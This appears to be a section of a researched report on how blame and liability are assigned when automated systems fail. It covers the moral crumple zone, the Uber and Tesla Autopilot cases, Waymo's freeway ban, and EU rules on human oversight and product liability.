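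This evidence shows that physical distance doesn't reliably protect crews from distress. It's unclear whether watching people die caused the distress, because drone crews also complained of long hours, changing shifts and too few staff. Medical records probably miss some cases, since a pilot who reports a problem may have to stop flying.

Milgram measured who kept giving shocks, while the drone surveys recorded how people felt later, so the surveys don't refute his findings. The same person can find it easy to fire and still be troubled by it afterwards, and many of Milgram's obedient volunteers were visibly distressed as they continued.

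Physical distance therefore seems to matter mostly because it usually reduces what a person sees and hears of the victim. Drone crews are physically distant but well informed about their targets, and some of them suffer as a result. Functional distance mattered more in the aircraft and delivery drone experiments, where everyone sat at the same kind of screen and felt less responsible as the computer made more of the choices. In the die-roll experiments, the important factor was how far people could avoid spelling out the lie. If they gave a vague instruction, they never had to state or even know exactly how the machine would cheat.

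### The moral crumple zone

Other people may disagree with an operator about who was responsible. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after an accident the public blames the nearest operator, which protects the technology's reputation. She takes the term from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain out. Workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

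Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management and design, but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that "human error" almost always means the operators' errors and leaves out those of the people who designed the control room or the managers who had put off repairs.

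She finds the same pattern after the crash of Air France Flight 447, when American headlines focused on the pilots and said little about the faulty speed probes, which Airbus had already begun to replace. Within days of the Uber crash in Tempe, before investigators had reported on the disabled emergency braking, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

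Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and partly because the technicians could not see that anything was wrong. Operators may therefore be most likely to be blamed right after a dramatic accident that they seem to have had some chance of preventing.

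The "nearest" person here can be physically far away. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) expects the same problem for people who supervise swarms of rescue drones remotely, unless organisations define in advance who is accountable for what. The remote assistant who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan, but was still the last identifiable person in the chain of decisions.

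Elish chose a few famous accidents to explain an idea, so her cases can't show how common the pattern is. It is also hard to tell from these cases how much blame the operators deserved. The Uber driver was looking at a phone, and other crews had coped with losing speed readings, the failure that began the Flight 447 accident. Experiments can at least keep the facts of the accident the same and change only who was in control.

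### When a person and a machine both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had people read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup steered into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing.

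When only the backup driver made a mistake, people blamed it far more than the other driver, by roughly 60 points on a 100-point scale in the first two studies. Whether the backup was human or a machine made no reliable difference. When both drivers failed, people blamed the human more than the machine, though the size of the gap varied widely.

| Study | People | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
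| Original stories | 786 | 16.9 points |
| Repeat with other types of car for comparison | 382 | 17.5 points |
| Car must hit either one pedestrian or five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| Story written as a news article | 375 | 10.7 points |
| News article, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The gap arose at least partly because people blamed the machine less when a human was the backup. They gave the machine 68 points of blame when it was both main driver and backup, but 57 when the backup was a human who also did nothing, although the machine had driven the same way.

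Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient towards carmakers, and suggest that national safety rules may be needed. Their most representative study only weakly supports this, because the difference it found was small, at 2.6 points out of 100. That might still matter in a close case, but it is much smaller than the 17 points in the first two studies, which recruited participants from an online site for paid tasks.

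Later experiments show that people don't always favour the machine. Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado found in 2021 that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes in difficult situations, even when the situation was harder for the car. In 2022, Peng Liu and Yong Du found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human did. In these experiments, people compared a machine's mistake with a human's, rather than dividing the blame when both had failed. People may expect more of machines in general but still blame a human who was there and could apparently have acted.

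In Awad and colleagues' stories, making a mistake affected a driver's blame much more than being the backup did, and who acted last doesn't explain the pattern. When both drivers failed, being the backup lowered a driver's blame by 6.8 points in one study, raised it by 1.7 in another, and made little difference in the rest.

Those stories don't settle the more important question of whether the human could have acted. The backup was supposed to step in, but the stories didn't mention how hard it is to react after a long period of watching. A reader who assumed that an attentive driver had plenty of time would reasonably blame the driver. In a 2022 study by Niek Beckers and colleagues, people put most of the blame for crashes of partially automated cars on the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid them.

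That is the best experimental evidence that people blame operators too much, but it isn't conclusive, because a driver who couldn't react in the last second may still deserve blame for having looked away a minute earlier. Researchers could test this by describing a driver who watched the road throughout and varying only the length of the warning, from ten seconds to the 0.2 seconds that the Uber driver had. If people blamed a driver with 0.2 seconds about as much as one with ten, they would be blaming the driver for not doing something that nobody could have done.

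## How do courts and regulators assign liability?

Courts apply a different legal test to each party that may be responsible for an accident. Suppose a remote agent tells a robotaxi that a closed road is open, and the car hits a worker. The agent may be liable for negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same job. The car's maker may be liable for a defective product if the car should have recognised the closure by itself, and in many countries the worker doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. The company running the service may be liable if, for example, it rushed its agents or never trained them. A court can also find several of them at fault and divide the damages among them. An employer usually has to pay for harm its staff carelessly cause at work, so the agent's mistake may cost the company more than it costs the agent.

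In a civil claim, the victim has to show only that their account is more likely than not to be true, while prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator can often restrict a dangerous system without proving that anybody was at fault.

### The Tempe crash

In its 2019 report on Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one the autumn before the crash. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. The NTSB also mentioned Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision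 to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired.

The legal consequences were much less evenly spread.

| | Rafaela Vasquez, the operator | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB's finding | Probable cause | Contributing cause |
| Criminal law | Charged with negligent homicide in 2020; pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 | A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability in 2019 |
| Penalty or payment | Three years' supervised probation | Settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum |
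| Regulation | – | Arizona suspended its road tests within days |

In this situation, a person is easier to prosecute than a company. Prosecutors had a video of Vasquez looking down, but many people had contributed to Uber's safety culture over several years. The NTSB's report could not correct this imbalance, because the agency investigates to prevent accidents and US law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages. Because of the plea and the settlement, no jury decided how far Uber's choices reduced Vasquez's responsibility. The criminal outcome fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, though Vasquez did neglect her only task.

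### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury divided the fault for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver's constant attention. He had pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph, above the 45 mph that Autopilot would have held on that road. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

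The evidence against McGee was strong. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. He knew it was his job to stop at signs. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

But Tesla's own records also counted against it. The owner's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and similar roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. Each strikeout switched Autopilot off, but he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive, and he often did. One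 of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla objected that this was speculation, but the judge let the jury hear it.

Stempel (2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before trial. She allowed the claims about design and inadequate warnings to continue because McGee's admission that he drove unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible.

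*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) explains Florida's two tests for a defective design. A court may ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The plaintiffs named three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

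In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla owed only that share of the compensation, but the jury added punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

| | Full compensation | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
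| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| Total | $129 million | About $243 million |

Although the jury blamed the driver, McGee, twice as much as Tesla, the punitive award meant that Tesla owed more than the entire compensation. Compensation totaled $129 million (Newsio, 2025), while Tesla owed $243 million (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million.

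In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Florida's attorney general, with support from Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the company would owe about $170 million in all.

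The Chamber of Commerce argues in its brief that the three features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. It also warns that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for imaginary threats, and that large awards discourage companies from developing safety technology. The first argument is weaker for two of the features, because Cadillac already sold a system that monitored the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. The argument about causation is stronger, because the plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee could have crashed while reaching for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Still, a driver who has to steer has more reason to look up, and McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

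Settlements may keep other juries from considering these questions soon. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) that Tesla settled a suit in September over a fatal crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine, and had settled another fatal case in June.

### Moving responsibility out of the driver's seat

Vasquez pleaded guilty more than five years after the Tempe crash, and Benavides's family waited over six years for a verdict. Some legislatures have instead decided in advance who is legally responsible for an automated car.

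Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the maker or software developer, to be responsible for how a self-driving car behaves. The person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", cannot be convicted of offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding, while the car is driving itself, but still has to insure the car and keep it roadworthy. If the car signals that the user must take over, this immunity ends after a set period, which must be long enough for a distracted driver to take in the traffic as well as grab the wheel. A car with nobody in charge on board must have a licensed operator. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to give regulators false safety information or withhold it. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

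Under a separate British law from 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the software, a sensor or a remote operator failed.

Germany has had a law on driverless vehicles since 2021. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, and the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state by itself. The vehicle's registered keeper is liable for injuries it causes even if nobody was careless, and the keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor. Remote driving has had its own rules since 1 December 2025, under a five-year trial, and these treat the person steering from afar as the driver, with a driver's duties. German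 law therefore distinguishes assistance from driving by what the person does to the vehicle, much as Shi and colleagues do.

California's new rules took effect in stages after their approval on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main changes:

- If a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police can send its manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance".
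- Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of the message.
- Remote drivers and assistants must meet licensing, permit and training requirements.
- The department can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars operate.

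Police have been able to issue the notices since 1 July, and a manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington. A notice is more like a report to the regulator than a speeding fine, so its effect depends on what the department does with it. The 30-second rule addresses a failure during the San Francisco power cut, when the city's dispatchers spent long periods on hold. Answering quickly will only help move a stopped car if the person who answers can do something about it.

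### The freeway order

In November 2026, California used its power to restrict Waymo's fleet. The company had paused freeway rides in May after its cars drove into construction zones. *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that this happened 13 times in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May, and that a recall followed in June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the cars were returning to freeways by late July.

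On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". A department spokesperson told KQED in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures.

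The California DMV's order applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It has no force outside California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

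On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning police directing traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signal before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished the software update for the second recall on 6 November.

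*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which involved a collision or injury. The freeway recall has no final repair, so for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. They still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and Potter adds that Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The department wants evidence that the driverless system can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has set no date for a decision.

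The regulator acted six days after the Burlingame incident, although no one had been harmed. It didn't need a trial or have to decide whether the software or a remote agent was at fault. Courts usually can't act that early because they need someone who has been harmed. The June recall was also meant to keep the cars out of construction zones, so the state now has good reason to test the next repair before lifting the order.

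### What the EU requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
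- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The deployer has duties of its own under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so giving an untrained employee an override button isn't enough. It must also monitor the system, suspend use if the system may present a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

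These rules were due to apply in August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts. Article 14 does not directly govern cars, which have separate EU approval rules.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes well what an overseer needs, but some of its requirements are hard to meet. It calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, although the trial with doctors in Pakistan suggested that awareness doesn't prevent it. The Act also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

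### Evidence under the new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. The directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for discrimination, so a job applicant rejected because of discrimination would need to use a different law.

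A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. That is hard when the maker holds all the technical records, so the directive changes the rules on evidence:

1. If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
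3. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect is likely can still benefit from a presumption. The same applies to causation.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Under the directive, a maker also cannot pay a victim less because somebody else contributed to the harm. Under such a rule, Tesla would have owed the victims of the Key Largo crash the full $129 million in compensation and could have tried to recover McGee's share from him. The total would still have been lower than the Florida verdict, because the directive itself does not provide for punitive damages.

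Under the directive, a maker can't reduce a victim's compensation by blaming an inattentive operator, though it may still argue that the operator was the only cause of the harm. If the software was sound, an oversight failure by a hospital or employer may fall outside the directive, and the victim would then have to rely on national negligence law.

### Do oversight rules demand the impossible?

The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 paper. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others required that officials be meaningfully involved. Green points to research suggesting that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, because they defer to bad advice and often overrule good advice. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe and let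 the agency and the vendor blame errors on the official who was supposed to catch them.

Green wants agencies to justify human oversight rather than simply remove it. Before the public or its representatives approve a system, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. This moves the burden of proof from the person overseeing the system to the agency that chose it.

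In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The combination can have faults that neither would have alone, such as a confused handover. The paper recommends regulating the person and machine as one system, as regulators already do in areas such as railways and nuclear power.

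They also distinguish nine roles that a human may have, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, slowing a process down, treating people with dignity and taking responsibility. This distinction is one of the better replies to Green, because a benefits officer who misses many of an algorithm's errors may still be able to listen to an applicant and explain a refusal. A law should specify which role the human is meant to have, though, because an officer chosen to explain decisions politely may be no use as a safeguard against errors.

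The evidence on whether people can correct automated systems is also less bleak than Green's argument suggests. People can catch errors when they have information the system lacks, as the child welfare staff in Allegheny County did. Article 14 also avoids part of Green's objection by requiring providers to design for oversight and deployers to train and support the people who carry it out. The Act's fines for breaching these duties fall on those organisations, not on the employee overseeing the system.

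Even so, Green is right about the missing evidence. An organisation could give its overseers training, authority and a stop button, and never find out whether they catch errors. Regulators could require it to plant known errors and report how many its overseers find. If they catch few, the organisation would have to change the system or stop relying on them. An employer could still discipline an overseer who misses something, but the employee could use the test results as evidence that the task was unreasonable.

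### Why logs matter

All of these rules depend on evidence of what happened. The 23 strikeouts in *Benavides* helped both sides because they showed that McGee had repeatedly ignored warnings and that Tesla had recorded this without restricting him. Without the log, the jury would have had to rely largely on the memory of McGee, who had been looking for his phone.

The plaintiffs almost didn't get some of the data. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key records from the crash. A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer showing that the car had sent the records to Tesla's servers within minutes of the collision. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. Few victims could afford such an investigation, which is the main argument for the EU's disclosure rules.

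Regulators also depend on companies' records. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company omitted the dragging from its first crash reports to NHTSA. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

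Logs can't settle every question. Tesla and the plaintiffs agreed that McGee had pressed the accelerator, but disagreed about whether this had disabled the automatic braking. No recording could show whether he would have looked up if Autopilot had been unavailable. Logs may also be gone by the time a victim brings a claim. The AI Act lets deployers delete them after six months in some cases, while the Product Liability Directive gives victims three years to bring a claim, counted from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was liable. The directive can require a company to disclose evidence only if the company still has it.

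Germany's law on driverless vehicles is more specific about which data to store. The vehicle's keeper has to store data including the software version, the commands sent to the vehicle from outside, and the delay and bandwidth of the connection whenever the technical supervisor intervenes or an accident happens. Investigators can then check whether a slow connection contributed to a supervisor's mistake. For remote assistance, a company should also save the pictures the agent saw and the exact question the car sent. If the company in the Austin school bus case had saved only the agent's "No", investigators could tell that the agent was wrong but not whether the bus's lights were visible on the screen.
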